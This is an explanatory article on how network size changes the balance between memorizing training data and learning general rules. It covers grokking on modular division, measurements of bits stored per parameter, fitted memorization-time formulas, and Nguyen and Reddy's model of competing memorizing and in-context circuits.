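# How model size shifts the race between memorization and generalization in neural networks

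## Two solutions, two learning times, and what a larger network can change

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of training examples. The weights may end up storing the examples one by one, like entries in a lookup table. This memorizing solution fails on new examples. The weights may instead implement the rule behind the data, a generalizing solution that also works on new examples. Both solutions score well on the training examples, so researchers tell them apart by testing the network on examples they held back.

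A network can fit its training data perfectly either by memorizing the examples or by learning the general rule, but the two solutions usually take different amounts of training to learn. Making the network larger changes both learning times and also lets it store more. Most of what researchers know about these effects comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the experimenter knows the rule exactly and can train hundreds of networks to compare.

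### One table, two solutions

Modular division is a standard test task. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96, and any larger result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97. Dividing *a* by *b* means finding the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. So 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3. Division by zero is excluded, so the full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. Researchers train the network on a random part of the table, often half, and test it on the rest. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 50 comes after 49.

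To memorize half of this table, a network has to store 4,656 answers, none of which helps it fill in the missing entries. Each answer is one of 97 possibilities and so takes about 6.6 bits, for a total of roughly 31,000 bits.

The rule is far more compact. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one base number, and dividing two powers means subtracting their exponents. For a network that sees only abstract symbols, division is therefore the same task as subtraction with a modulus one smaller (zero aside), and subtraction with wraparound is rotation around a circle. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) studied this circular method for addition modulo 67. Once they had placed the numbers on a circle by hand, twenty trained parameters were enough for perfect accuracy. They then found the same method in a network of 3,216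 parameters trained from random weights.

Because the task is artificial, it is easy to see when a network learns the rule. A network that has only memorized entries in a division table scores close to chance on the held-back ones. With photographs or text, the two solutions are harder to tell apart, because a stored example often helps with a similar new one.

### Grokking as Power and colleagues first reported it

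Power and colleagues (2021) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the division table. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Its training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Its accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near one million. Power and colleagues used the term grokking for high accuracy on new examples that arrives long after the network has fitted the training examples.

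That curve is an extreme case, because Power and colleagues left out the usual penalty on large weights to show how late generalization can begin. The two accuracy curves ran much closer together when more of the table was in the training set, and the delay before generalization grew quickly as the training set shrank. In a related task, composing permutations of five objects, when they trained on about 25 to 30% of the table, each 1% cut in training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. The time to fit the training data changed little, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. For some operations, the network never generalized. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it only memorized the training data, even with 95% of the table to train on.

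Later work has made grokking look less like a fixed property of arithmetic. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), Manir and Rupa compared architectures under matched training settings. They found that weight decay, the penalty that Power and colleagues had left out, governs whether and when grokking occurs, while architecture mostly affects stability and speed. Any claim about the effect of model size therefore depends on how the models were trained.

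### Size, weight decay and the two clocks

Width is the number of units in each layer of a network, and depth is the number of layers. The parameter count is the total number of weights, and it follows from the other two. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on modular division and give the count explicitly. For width *d* and modulus *p* it is

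*P* = 32*d*² + (2*p* + 9)*d*.

With *p* = 97, a width of 128 gives about 550,000 parameters and a width of 256 gives about 2.15 million. Doubling the width nearly quadruples the count, while each extra layer of the same width adds a fixed amount. A "larger network" may be wider or deeper, so two networks with equal parameter counts may have quite different shapes.

Weight decay is a training penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, so only those that help fit the data stay large. Pearce and colleagues show its effect on a toy task in which a network receives thirty binary digits and must report whether the first three contain an odd number of ones. While the network memorizes, it uses all thirty digits. Weight decay then removes the connections to the 27 irrelevant digits, and test accuracy jumps when the last of them disappear. The outcome depends on the strength of the penalty. If the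 penalty is too weak, the network continues to memorize. With a somewhat stronger penalty, it memorizes first and generalizes later. A still stronger penalty makes it learn the rule directly, and one that is too strong stops it from learning anything.

Memorization time is the training needed to fit the data by storing it. This is hard to measure on a real task, because training accuracy may rise from learning the rule as well as from storage. Song and Ye therefore use random-label data, which has no rule to learn, and measure the training needed to reach 99% training accuracy. Generalization time is the training needed for accuracy on unseen examples to pass a set threshold, also 99% in their case. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measures both times on the real task, with thresholds of 99% for training accuracy and 95% for test accuracy.

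The generalization delay is the time, within one training run, between fitting the training data and performing well on unseen data. If the memorization time was measured on random labels, subtracting it from the generalization time does not give this delay, because the two times come from different training runs on different data.

These conventions can change the measured learning times. When Song and Ye scored training accuracy after each pass through the data instead of during it, memorization times on the same configurations were two to fourteen times shorter, and the factor varied with width. A network can also learn a useful feature before its accuracy crosses the chosen threshold. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) separates three events: fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy. In the simple model it analyses, the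 remaining effects of fitting noise can keep test accuracy low even when the network has nearly learned the useful feature.

Now suppose that a larger network speeds up both clocks, but unequally. The numbers here are invented.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization time | 1,000 steps | 200 steps |
| Generalization time | 5,000 steps | 4,500 steps |
| Generalization delay | 4,000 steps | 4,300 steps |

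The larger network generalizes 500 steps earlier than the smaller one, but its delay between memorization and generalization is 300 steps longer because it memorizes 800 steps earlier. Researchers studying these same networks could therefore correctly report that larger models generalize sooner or that they have a longer delay, depending on which measure they plot. The contrast is greater as a ratio, since generalization takes 5 times as long as memorization in the smaller network and 22.5 times as long in the larger one.

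Published work differs in which of these quantities it studies. Kataria fits a formula to generalization time, whereas *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tries to explain why the delay is so long. Showing how one of these quantities changes with model size does not show how the other changes.

### Steps, epochs, examples and computation

Differing units of time add a further complication. A step is one update of the weights, made after the network processes a batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The first grokking run trained on half the division table in batches of 512, or about ten steps per epoch, so its million steps were roughly 100,000 epochs. If the batch is the whole training set, as in Kataria's experiments, a step and an epoch are the same. Some researchers instead count examples seen (steps multiplied by batch size), and others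 count computation, the total number of arithmetic operations.

Comparisons between dataset sizes depend on whether learning time is measured in steps or epochs. If doubling the data halves the number of epochs a network needs, the number of steps stays the same at a fixed batch size, so learning is faster when measured in epochs but not in steps.

When comparing networks of different sizes, computation is the unit of learning time most likely to reverse a result. Suppose the larger network in the table is twice as wide, so that each of its steps takes about four times as much computation. If one step of the smaller network counts as one unit, the smaller network generalizes after 5,000 units and the larger after 18,000. The larger network generalizes in fewer steps but uses more than three times as much computation.

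Measurements show the same reversal. Kataria trained 384 configurations of a simple layered network on modular addition and division, at widths of 128, 256 and 512. Each doubling of width cut the steps to generalization by a factor of about 1.2. But the computation per step grows with the square of the width, so the total computation needed rises about 3.3-fold per doubling. The exact factor is unreliable because it comes from three widths, with one random starting point for nearly every configuration, and the fitted exponent, −0.27, has a standard error of 0.10. The direction of the reversal is more reliable, because doubling the width would have to cut the number of steps fourfold to break even in computation, far more than the measured reduction.

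### What size may alter

The most basic outcome is whether the generalizing solution forms at all, though "never" here means "not within the training budget". Kataria stopped every run at 150,000 steps, by which point 297 of the 356 completed runs had generalized. Some of the other 59 might have generalized with more training. When the solution does form, size may change when it forms and how long after memorization. Those two times can move in opposite directions, as they do in the invented numbers.

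*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) sorts training outcomes into four phases, based on how many steps a network takes to reach 90% accuracy on the training and validation data. In comprehension, the network reaches that level on both without a long wait. In grokking, validation accuracy gets there late, and in memorization it never does. In confusion, the network falls short even on the training data. A change in size could move a network from any of these phases to another, so "size delays generalization" and "size prevents generalization" may describe neighbouring regions of the same phase diagram.

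This map does not cover generalizing solutions that form and later disappear. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) observed such a solution in a small transformer. The network could use in-weights learning, which recalls a label stored during training, or in-context learning, which takes the label from an example in the input. Only in-context learning works for new items. When the network was trained for much longer, with a stronger penalty on the weights of the part that reads the context, its in-context accuracy fell back to chance. Researchers who stopped training at the first success would classify such a network as one that generalizes.

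### Storage limits or learning speed

Researchers have proposed two broad hypotheses for why size matters. One is based on capacity, the number of bits of arbitrary information that a network of a given size can be trained to store. A network too small to store the training answers can fit them only by learning the rule. If the network is large enough to store them, it can memorize them first and learn the rule later.

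The other hypothesis is that the network may be able to learn both solutions, and the outcome depends on which one it learns first. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error, so once one solution gives the right answers on the training examples, little error remains to drive learning of the other. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) describes grokking as a case where the network learns patterns that generalize well more slowly than patterns that generalize poorly, and proposes that increasing a network's size acts much like increasing its training time. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) likewise includes slower learning of the generalizing solution as one of its conditions for grokking.

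The storage hypothesis predicts that, as a network grows, delays in generalization begin at the size where capacity matches the bits in the training answers. The speed hypothesis predicts that they begin where memorization becomes faster than generalization, which may be a much larger size. Song and Ye found that small transformers with capacity well above what their training data required still generalized with no delay, which is hard to reconcile with a pure storage account. Earlier evidence against that account comes from the original grokking experiments, in which Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones and the network still fitted every one of them. The network therefore had spare storage capacity, yet with up to 1,000 wrong answers it generalized almost as well as before.

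Nguyen and Reddy conclude that learning speed determines whether their network memorizes or generalizes, but that the architecture determines whether speed or capacity is the constraint. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of both constraints in the same two-layer transformer, which they trained on sequences from a varying number of random processes. When the number of processes exceeded a first threshold, the network learned the general method before it could memorize the processes, and they attribute this threshold to a race between the two solutions. Between this threshold and a second, higher one, the network still memorized the processes if it was trained long enough. Above the second threshold, it kept the general method, apparently because it could no longer represent so many processes reliably.

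## How much and how fast networks of different sizes memorize

Both hypotheses depend on how many bits a network can store and how long it takes to store them. Researchers measure these two quantities on random-label data.

### Counting stored bits

When training labels are assigned at random, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others, so accuracy on held-out examples stays at chance however long training lasts. If the trained network's accuracy on the training examples is above chance, its weights must have stored information about those labels during training.

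The number of stored bits follows from the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct labels. For *n* examples with *V* possible labels, Song and Ye define total memorization as

*M* = Σ [log₂ *V* + log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)],

where *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example *i*, and the sum runs over all *n* examples. The first term is the number of bits needed to write the label down without any help. The second subtracts the bits that are still missing. For modulus 113, Song and Ye use *V* = 115, because the network's vocabulary also includes the operator and the equals sign, and each label takes 6.85 bits. A network that spreads its probability evenly scores zero on an example. If it gives the correct label a probability of one half, only one bit is missing and it scores 5.85.

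To find a network's capacity, the experimenter retrains it from scratch on larger and larger random datasets. Total memorization rises in step with the amount of data, then levels off at the network's capacity.

### What happens when the data exceed capacity

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues developed this method for language models. They trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture, a transformer design from 2019, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The training data were sequences of 64 tokens, the units in which language models process text. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. They trained every network for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences and repeated each dataset size with five random seeds.

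The networks stored small datasets completely. With larger ones, total memorization leveled off at an amount roughly proportional to the parameter count, about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equal to the information in 36,000 of the random sequences. Doubling the dataset beyond that point did not raise the total, so the network stored half as much about each sequence on average.

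These figures are lower bounds, since training may miss weight settings that store more. When trained on 8 million sequences, one network had stored only a little over half of its plateau amount by the end of the run, and Morris and colleagues expect it would have stored more with further training.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether the ratio of capacity to data still matters in much larger networks. They used membership inference, the task of telling whether a sequence was in a network's training data from the network's error on it. This gets harder as the dataset grows relative to the network. They fitted a formula for membership inference scores on small networks, then used it to choose dataset sizes for networks of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the measured scores were within about 0.03 of the predictions of 0.55 and 0.95. Where the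 formula predicted 0.75, the measured scores were 0.66 for the smaller network and 0.71 for the larger.

A network trained on real text both memorizes sequences and learns general patterns. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compared each network with a reference model trained on far more text, and counted as memorized only the information about the training sequences that the network held and the reference model lacked. As the dataset grew, this quantity rose and then fell. Error on unseen text got worse just before the dataset contained more bits than the network could hold, and began to improve only after that point, a pattern known as double descent. One theory they offer is that a network without room to store individual sequences has to share information between them, and this shared information generalizes.

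Morris and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when a network's capacity fills. However, they compare separate networks trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas grokking originally meant delayed generalization within a single training run. Their result supports the idea that filling a network's capacity pushes it towards general patterns, but it doesn't show whether a network with spare capacity will memorize first.

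### Why estimates of bits per parameter differ

Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter in their two-layer transformers, less than a quarter of the figure for GPT-2 networks. An earlier version of their paper reported 2.16 for the same family of transformers. A much older result, cited by Morris and colleagues, puts the limit for a single-layer network at 2 bits per parameter. Each number applies only to one kind of network trained in one way.

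Part of the variation comes from the architecture. Across the 16 combinations of width and depth that Morris and colleagues measured in 16-bit arithmetic, the estimates ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. Numerical precision made surprisingly little difference. Using 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing.

Training has a larger effect on how much a network memorizes. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), measured about 2 bits per parameter when a network saw each fact 1,000 times and about 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Song and Ye's standard settings also make storage hard. They use a strong weight decay of 1.0, and their timing runs add dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the units at each step. Batch size matters as well. In one set of 45 random-label runs that filled a large share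 of the network's capacity, only 5 reached 99% training accuracy within 5,000 epochs with batches of 128 examples. With the full dataset in each batch, 31 of 45 did, despite making far fewer updates.

These differences do not affect whether the network in the first grokking experiments could memorize its training data. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the 400,000-parameter transformer that Power and colleagues trained would hold about 314,000 bits, ten times what half the division table requires.

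### Width, layers and the embedding table

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the number of facts a transformer can store grows exponentially with its width, which at first appears incompatible with any fixed number of bits per parameter. The facts are triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), and the network must name the object when given the subject and the relation. It passes only if it recalls every fact for 50 consecutive steps within 40,000 steps.

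They built four kinds of dataset:

- In the uniform dataset, every subject has three relations, each with a random object.
- In the symmetric dataset, every fact implies its mirror image, as with siblings.
- In the two-hop dataset, the third relation follows from the other two, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent".
- In the power-law dataset, the network sees some facts far more often than others.

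For each dataset size they tuned the training settings and searched for the narrowest one-layer network that passed. On uniform data the minimum width rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 facts, close to the curve

*d* = 2.756 ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09,

where *N* is the number of facts. Once *N* is large, about two extra units of width are enough to double it. Power-law data behaved much like uniform data. Symmetric and two-hop data needed less width from 360 facts upwards, because the network could derive some facts from others. The evidence for a logarithm over a power law comes from the three largest datasets. With 6,240 facts or fewer, the statistical test could not tell the two curves apart.

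The number of bits a network appears to store per parameter depends on whether the count includes the embedding table, which holds one row of *d* trainable numbers for every subject and relation. Basareh and colleagues gave each subject its own symbol, so the table grew with the dataset, from 25% of all parameters in the smallest experiment to 99% in the largest. Counting only the parameters outside the table makes the largest network appear to store about 152 bits in each, more than a 32-bit number can hold. When every parameter is counted, the figure is 2.04 to 2.19 bits at the six largest dataset sizes.

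A constant number of bits per parameter is enough to make the required width grow with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With *n* subjects, each object takes log₂ *n* bits to specify. Each subject has three facts, which take 3 log₂ *n* bits, and adds *d* parameters to the table, where *d* is the width. At 2.2 bits per parameter, the table alone needs a width of about 3 log₂ *n* / 2.2. For 16,640 subjects, that is about 19, the width that Basareh and colleagues measured.

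They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of subjects. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 subjects and 96 relations, the table was far smaller and the network needed a width of 45. Counting all parameters, the first network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8, a difference of less than a fifth despite the more than sevenfold difference in width.

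Basareh and colleagues kept the width at 8, varied the number of layers, and looked for the largest uniform dataset that each network could store. The 16-layer network stored 6.6 times as many facts as the one-layer network. The last two columns of the table below follow from their parameter formula.

| Layers | Facts stored | All parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 2,900 | 2.0 |
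| 2 | 1,580 | 6,000 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 10,400 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3,290 | 15,800 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4,850 | 26,900 | 1.9 |

The number of facts grows clearly more slowly than the number of layers, but the storage per parameter changes much less. Adding layers does not widen the table, and each fact takes more bits to specify when there are more possible objects. The decline after four layers may partly reflect the training budget, since one-layer networks typically finished halfway through it, while deeper ones used 77 to 91%.

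The tuning protocol affects these results as much as the architecture does. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed outside the table grew faster than the number of facts, and the advantage of symmetric and two-hop data disappeared. With full tuning, networks built on OLMo-3, a newer architecture, stored 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of about 14.

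For networks with a fixed vocabulary, such as those trained on modular division, parameter count is still a reasonable first guide to capacity. The exponential result gives no reason to expect that doubling such a network's width would multiply its storage capacity by a huge factor.

### Memorization slows down as a network fills up

A network slightly larger than the minimum size needed to store its data can take a very long time to do so. Basareh and colleagues found that the number of training steps rises steeply as the width approaches the minimum. Song and Ye derived a formula for this dependence from the memorization times of transformers of many widths. The times form a separate curve for each dataset when plotted against parameter count, but fall roughly on a single curve when plotted against the capacity fraction.

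The capacity fraction is *f* = *K* / (*C* × *P*), where *K* is the number of bits in the labels, *C* is the capacity per parameter and *P* is the parameter count. For values of *f* between 0.018 and 0.513, Song and Ye fitted

*T* = 12.068 × exp(11.109 *f*),

with *T* in epochs. The uncertainty about *C* does no harm to these predictions. A larger *C* would make every *f* smaller and the fitted coefficient larger by the same factor, so the times would stay the same.

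Take modulus 113. Half of the division table gives 6,328 training examples, and at 6.85 bits each their labels amount to about 43,300 bits. Dividing by 0.785 puts the storage threshold near 55,000 parameters, which is a width of about 38. The formula then gives these times for larger networks:

| Parameters | Approximate width | Capacity fraction | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 75 | 0.28 | 259 |
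| 400,000 | 108 | 0.14 | 56 |
| 800,000 | 154 | 0.07 | 26 |
| 1,600,000 | 220 | 0.03 | 18 |

The first doubling makes memorization 4.6 times faster, the second 2.2 times and the third only about 1.5 times. As *f* approaches zero, the exponential approaches 1 and the time approaches 12 epochs, so past a certain size, adding parameters hardly speeds up memorization. The remaining time depends on how quickly training moves the weights. When Song and Ye cut the learning rate to a tenth at a width of 216, where storage space is plentiful, memorization time rose from 17 epochs to about 120.

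Increasing network size stops helping sooner when training is measured in computation rather than epochs. If the computation per epoch is proportional to the parameter count, the formula predicts that a network with about 610,000 parameters, at a capacity fraction of 0.09, needs the least computation to memorize this dataset. The 1.6-million-parameter network in the table finishes in fewer epochs than the 800,000-parameter one but uses about a third more computation.

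### How far the formula holds

The formula is an empirical fit without a derivation. It fits well in the middle of its range. In runs with new random seeds, a network of width 64 took 814 epochs on average and one of width 216 took 17, compared with fitted values of about 800 and 18.

The formula underestimates training time nearer to capacity. At a width of 56 and a capacity fraction of 0.49, it gives about 2,700 epochs, but the two networks that Song and Ye trained needed 10,416 and 11,724. Their main runs stopped at 5,000 epochs, so the fit could not include measured times this long. At a fraction of 0.56, neither of two networks had finished after 30,000 epochs, though both had nearly twice as many parameters as the storage threshold requires. Under these training settings, a network could have enough capacity to memorize the data and still not do so in a practical time.

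The floor of 12 epochs is also uncertain. Song and Ye fitted a second exponential to the more heavily loaded networks, and that curve levels off near 3 epochs. Most runs in its range never reached 99% accuracy within the budget, so the fit includes no times from them. A single exponential therefore summarizes the measurements over a limited range and is unreliable at either end.

Song and Ye ruled out one simple explanation for the shape. If training worked like trying random weight settings until one fit every label, each added label would multiply the training time. A network of 100,000 parameters with *f* at 0.275 would then take about *e* to the power 15,000 times as long as an empty one, but the measured exponent is about 4. Gradient-based training evidently finds solutions far more directly, though it remains unexplained why the time depends so closely on the fraction of capacity in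 use.

### Random labels compared with real data

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), which predates the work on grokking, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. Extra capacity sped up the fitting of both, but the speedup was larger for noise. A plausible reason is that real examples share patterns, so a network can fit them by storing fewer bits and gains less from extra capacity.

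Song and Ye note that larger networks also memorize faster in language modelling. In their own experiments on modular division, the time to memorize falls more steeply with parameter count than the time to generalize, so memorization is faster once a network is large enough.

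## Theory: memorizing and generalizing circuits that compete for the same loss

Under the speed hypothesis, whichever solution a network learns first leaves little error to drive learning of the other. Nguyen and Reddy analyzed this competition mathematically in a small transformer. Their equations give the data diversity at which the network switches from memorizing to generalizing, and imply that enlarging the part of the network that memorizes should change this threshold.

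### The task

Before training, Nguyen and Reddy generate *K* items, each a list of 63 random numbers, and randomly label each one +1 or −1. In each training example, the network receives *N* of these items (usually 100) with their labels, followed by a target item whose label it has to predict. The target is always a copy of one of the *N* items, so the correct label is in the input.

The network can therefore answer from the labels it has stored (in-weights learning) or from the target's copy in the input (in-context learning). To measure in-context learning, Nguyen and Reddy test the network on sequences made entirely of new items. To measure in-weights learning, they use training items but leave the target's copy out of the context, so the network has to rely on its stored labels.

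Their transformer has one attention layer, which compares the target with the items in the context and retrieves information from them, followed by a three-layer feedforward block with a hidden width of 512. With 100 items in the context, the network switches methods at a threshold, *K**, of about *K* = 10,000. Well below *K**, it recalls stored labels and fails on new items. Well above *K**, it labels new items correctly but does not recall the stored labels. Its accuracy on new items stays at chance early in training and then jumps to nearly perfect.

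### Two parts whose outputs add

To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy replace the transformer with a simpler model based on two assumptions. The first is that the feedforward block does all the memorizing, the attention head does all the looking up, and the network adds their outputs:

*z* = *z*(feedforward) + *z*(attention).

The sum *z* is a score, which the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) converts into the probability that the label is +1. A score of zero gives a probability of 1/2.

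The second assumption is that two numbers, β and *w*, capture what matters about the attention head. β controls how strongly attention concentrates on items that resemble the target, and *w* controls how much the retrieved label counts towards the score. Two different random items in many dimensions have almost nothing in common, so the target's copy receives a share of attention equal to

exp(β) / (exp(β) + *N* − 1).

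With 100 items in the context, this share is 1% when β is 0 and about 92% when β is 7. Once both β and *w* are large, the network has learned to look up labels. The feedforward block keeps its full size in this model and trains in the usual way.

### Why memorization slows the attention head

If the network gives the correct label a probability *p*, its loss on that example is −log *p*, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the score has size 1 − *p*. The feedforward block and the attention head both add to this score, so they learn from the same error signal. Suppose the feedforward block alone raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99. The signal drops from 0.5 to 0.01, so the attention head learns from that example fifty times more slowly.

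Nguyen and Reddy write *c*₁ for the average of 1 − *p* over all *K* items, calculated from the feedforward block's output alone. It starts near one half and approaches zero as the block memorizes. Early in training, the two attention parameters change at the rates

*dw*/*dt* = (*c*₁/*N*) × (exp(β) − *c*₂*w*)

*dβ*/*dt* = (*c*₁/*N*) × *w* exp(β),

where *t* is proportional to the number of training steps. The quantity *c*₂ is another average over the feedforward block's outputs. It stays between 0 and 1, and the term that contains it slightly restrains the growth of *w*.

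Both rates contain the factor *c*₁/*N*, where *c*₁ is the unexplained error. The 1/*N* appears because attention starts spread evenly over the context, so the one useful label makes up only a small fraction of what the head retrieves. Growth is slow at first and then accelerates, because a larger *w* makes β grow faster and a larger β makes both grow faster. This is why accuracy stays flat for a long time and then jumps.

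For most of this time, until the jump, the attention head contributes so little to the score that the feedforward block memorizes as fast as it would alone. After the jump, the error left for the feedforward block is multiplied by about exp(−*w*). At *w* = 5, this makes memorization roughly 150 times slower but doesn't stop it.

This slow memorization also explains how a network can later lose its in-context ability. As the feedforward block stores more labels, less error remains to keep *w* large, and any weight decay on *w* eventually shrinks it back towards zero. The model predicts that in-context learning lasts if there is no weight decay on *w*.

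### When the generalizing circuit forms

The rate equations also show how long the jump takes to arrive. Suppose *w* starts at zero and β at a small value β₀. The *c*₂ term is then negligible early on, and dividing one equation by the other gives *w* = √(2(β − β₀)). Putting this into the equation for β and integrating until β becomes very large gives the condition

*N* √(2π) exp(−β₀) ≈ *I_K*(*t*), where *I_K*(*t*) = 2 ∫ *c*₁ *dt*, taken from 0 to *t*.

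The left side depends only on the context length and the starting weights. The right side increases with training time, but more slowly as the network memorizes. Before the network has memorized anything, *c*₁ is one half and the right side increases at the same rate as time. When *c*₁ falls to a quarter, the right side increases half as fast.

With an unlimited supply of different items, the feedforward block can't memorize anything and the clock never slows. The left side is therefore the time the attention head needs without competition, which Nguyen and Reddy call *t_ICL*. For a finite set of items, the clock may stop before reaching this value. The generalizing circuit forms only if

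*t_ICL* < *I_K*(∞).

*I_K*(∞) is the effective memorization time, the total that the clock reaches if training continues forever.

A numerical example shows how sharp this condition is. With *N* = 100 and β₀ = 0, *t_ICL* is about 250 in the model's units. Suppose, for illustration, that *c*₁ decays exponentially. If the effective memorization time is 1,000, the circuit forms at about 290, only slightly later than it would without competition. If the memorization time is 500, the circuit forms at about 350, and if it is 260, at about 850. If it is 240, the circuit never forms. Long delays occur only in a narrow band just above the threshold, so most networks either generalize fairly early or not at all.

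### Limited by storage or by speed

The condition separates two regimes. In the storage-limited regime, which Nguyen and Reddy call capacity-constrained, the feedforward block never finishes memorizing, so some error always remains. *I_K*(*t*) therefore grows without limit, and the attention head eventually learns to look up labels, however slowly. The threshold in this regime is the smallest *K* at which the block cannot memorize everything.

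A large network can also enter this regime if the data are very uneven. When a few items appear constantly and most are very rare, the network doesn't memorize the rare ones, so they can dominate the loss. *I_K*(*t*) may then keep growing even though the network has enough storage.

In the speed-limited regime, the feedforward block can memorize every label, and *I_K*(∞) is finite. The threshold *K** is the number of items at which the effective memorization time equals *t_ICL*. Above *K**, the attention head learns to look up the labels before the feedforward block has removed most of the error.

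To find out which regime applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained the feedforward block alone to memorize between 500 and 50,000 items. The error fell fast enough to make *I_K*(∞) finite across this range, and the block memorized sets of up to 10,000 items almost perfectly. Since the full transformer switches near 10,000 items, they concluded that speed determines where it switches.

A rough parameter count supports them. A three-layer block of this width has about 300,000 weights, and 10,000 binary labels hold only 10,000 bits. Even at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in their transformers, the block could store more than twenty times that much.

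The same runs showed how memorization time depends on the number of items:

*I_K*(∞) ∝ *K*^0.7.

Ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorize. The exponent is empirical, and Nguyen and Reddy know of no theory that predicts it for this kind of network. Because *t_ICL* is proportional to *N*, setting the two times equal gives a threshold proportional to *N*^(1/0.7), or about *N*^1.43.

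### Tests on the original transformer

Nguyen and Reddy then trained full transformers at many values of *K* for several context lengths and located the threshold from the accuracy on new items. The threshold grew as *N* to the power 1.41, close to the predicted 1.43. The prediction used memorization times from the feedforward block trained alone and was not fitted to the transformer's own thresholds.

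A fixed storage limit alone also can't easily explain why the threshold rises with *N*, because a longer context doesn't change the number of labels that the network would have to store.

They also measured *t_ICL* directly by generating new items at every training step, which made memorization useless. Across about 100 random starting points for each context length, the median time to reach 95% accuracy was proportional to *N*, as the equations require. Some runs took far longer than the median. The model accounts for this long tail because *t_ICL* depends exponentially on the starting value β₀, and lowering β₀ by 0.7 doubles the time.

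Near the threshold, at *K* = 9,666, Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for up to roughly 450,000 steps. Most either learned early to look labels up or never did. Starting weights alone could therefore determine whether the same architecture generalized from the same amount of data.

The theory also predicts that a slight imbalance of labels in the context helps the network learn to look labels up. Random sampling usually produces slightly more of one label than the other, and the target is slightly more likely to have the more common one. This weak correlation pushes *w* in the useful direction before the attention head can find the right item. When Nguyen and Reddy forced every context to contain exactly 50 labels of each kind, the threshold rose sharply and many runs never learned to look labels up, even with more than 30,000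 items.

### How separate the two parts are

The assumption that memorization and lookup happen in separate parts is a simplification. Nguyen and Reddy note that they chose the minimal model because it reproduces the transformer's behaviour, and did not derive it from the transformer. In a real transformer, the attention head's output passes through the feedforward block, so a change to that block could affect both solutions.

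Evidence for a division of labour comes from a different task. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained three-block transformers to infer a linear relation from examples in the context. When the training data contained few distinct relations, the networks first handled new relations well, then lost much of this ability as they memorized the training set.

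Bernstein and colleagues then edited the trained weights, keeping only the directions in weight space to which the network's outputs were most sensitive on average. Information about individual training relations should lie mostly in the directions they removed. Editing the feedforward part of the second block improved performance on new relations and worsened it on memorized ones. The edit recovered about half of the performance lost since the best point in training. The same edit to the attention part of that block harmed performance on both.

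This supports the first assumption for memorization but doesn't establish that the parts are independent. In the two-layer transformer that Gibson and colleagues analysed, the memorizing circuit needed both attention and feedforward blocks, and the generalizing circuit also passed through a feedforward block. The cleaner separation in the minimal model may hold only for very small networks or simple tasks.

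### What a larger feedforward block would do

We can infer a prediction about size from the model, but Nguyen and Reddy did not test it. They kept the hidden width at 512 throughout, including in the supplementary experiments, which varied the context length and the weight decay on attention and repeated one test with two transformer layers.

Suppose a larger feedforward block halves the effective memorization time at every *K* and leaves *t_ICL* unchanged. *K*^0.7 must then double before memorization again takes as long as generalization, so the threshold number of items rises by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. If the smaller network switched at 10,000 items, the larger one would switch at about 27,000. With a dataset of 20,000 items, the smaller network would generalize and the larger one would memorize.

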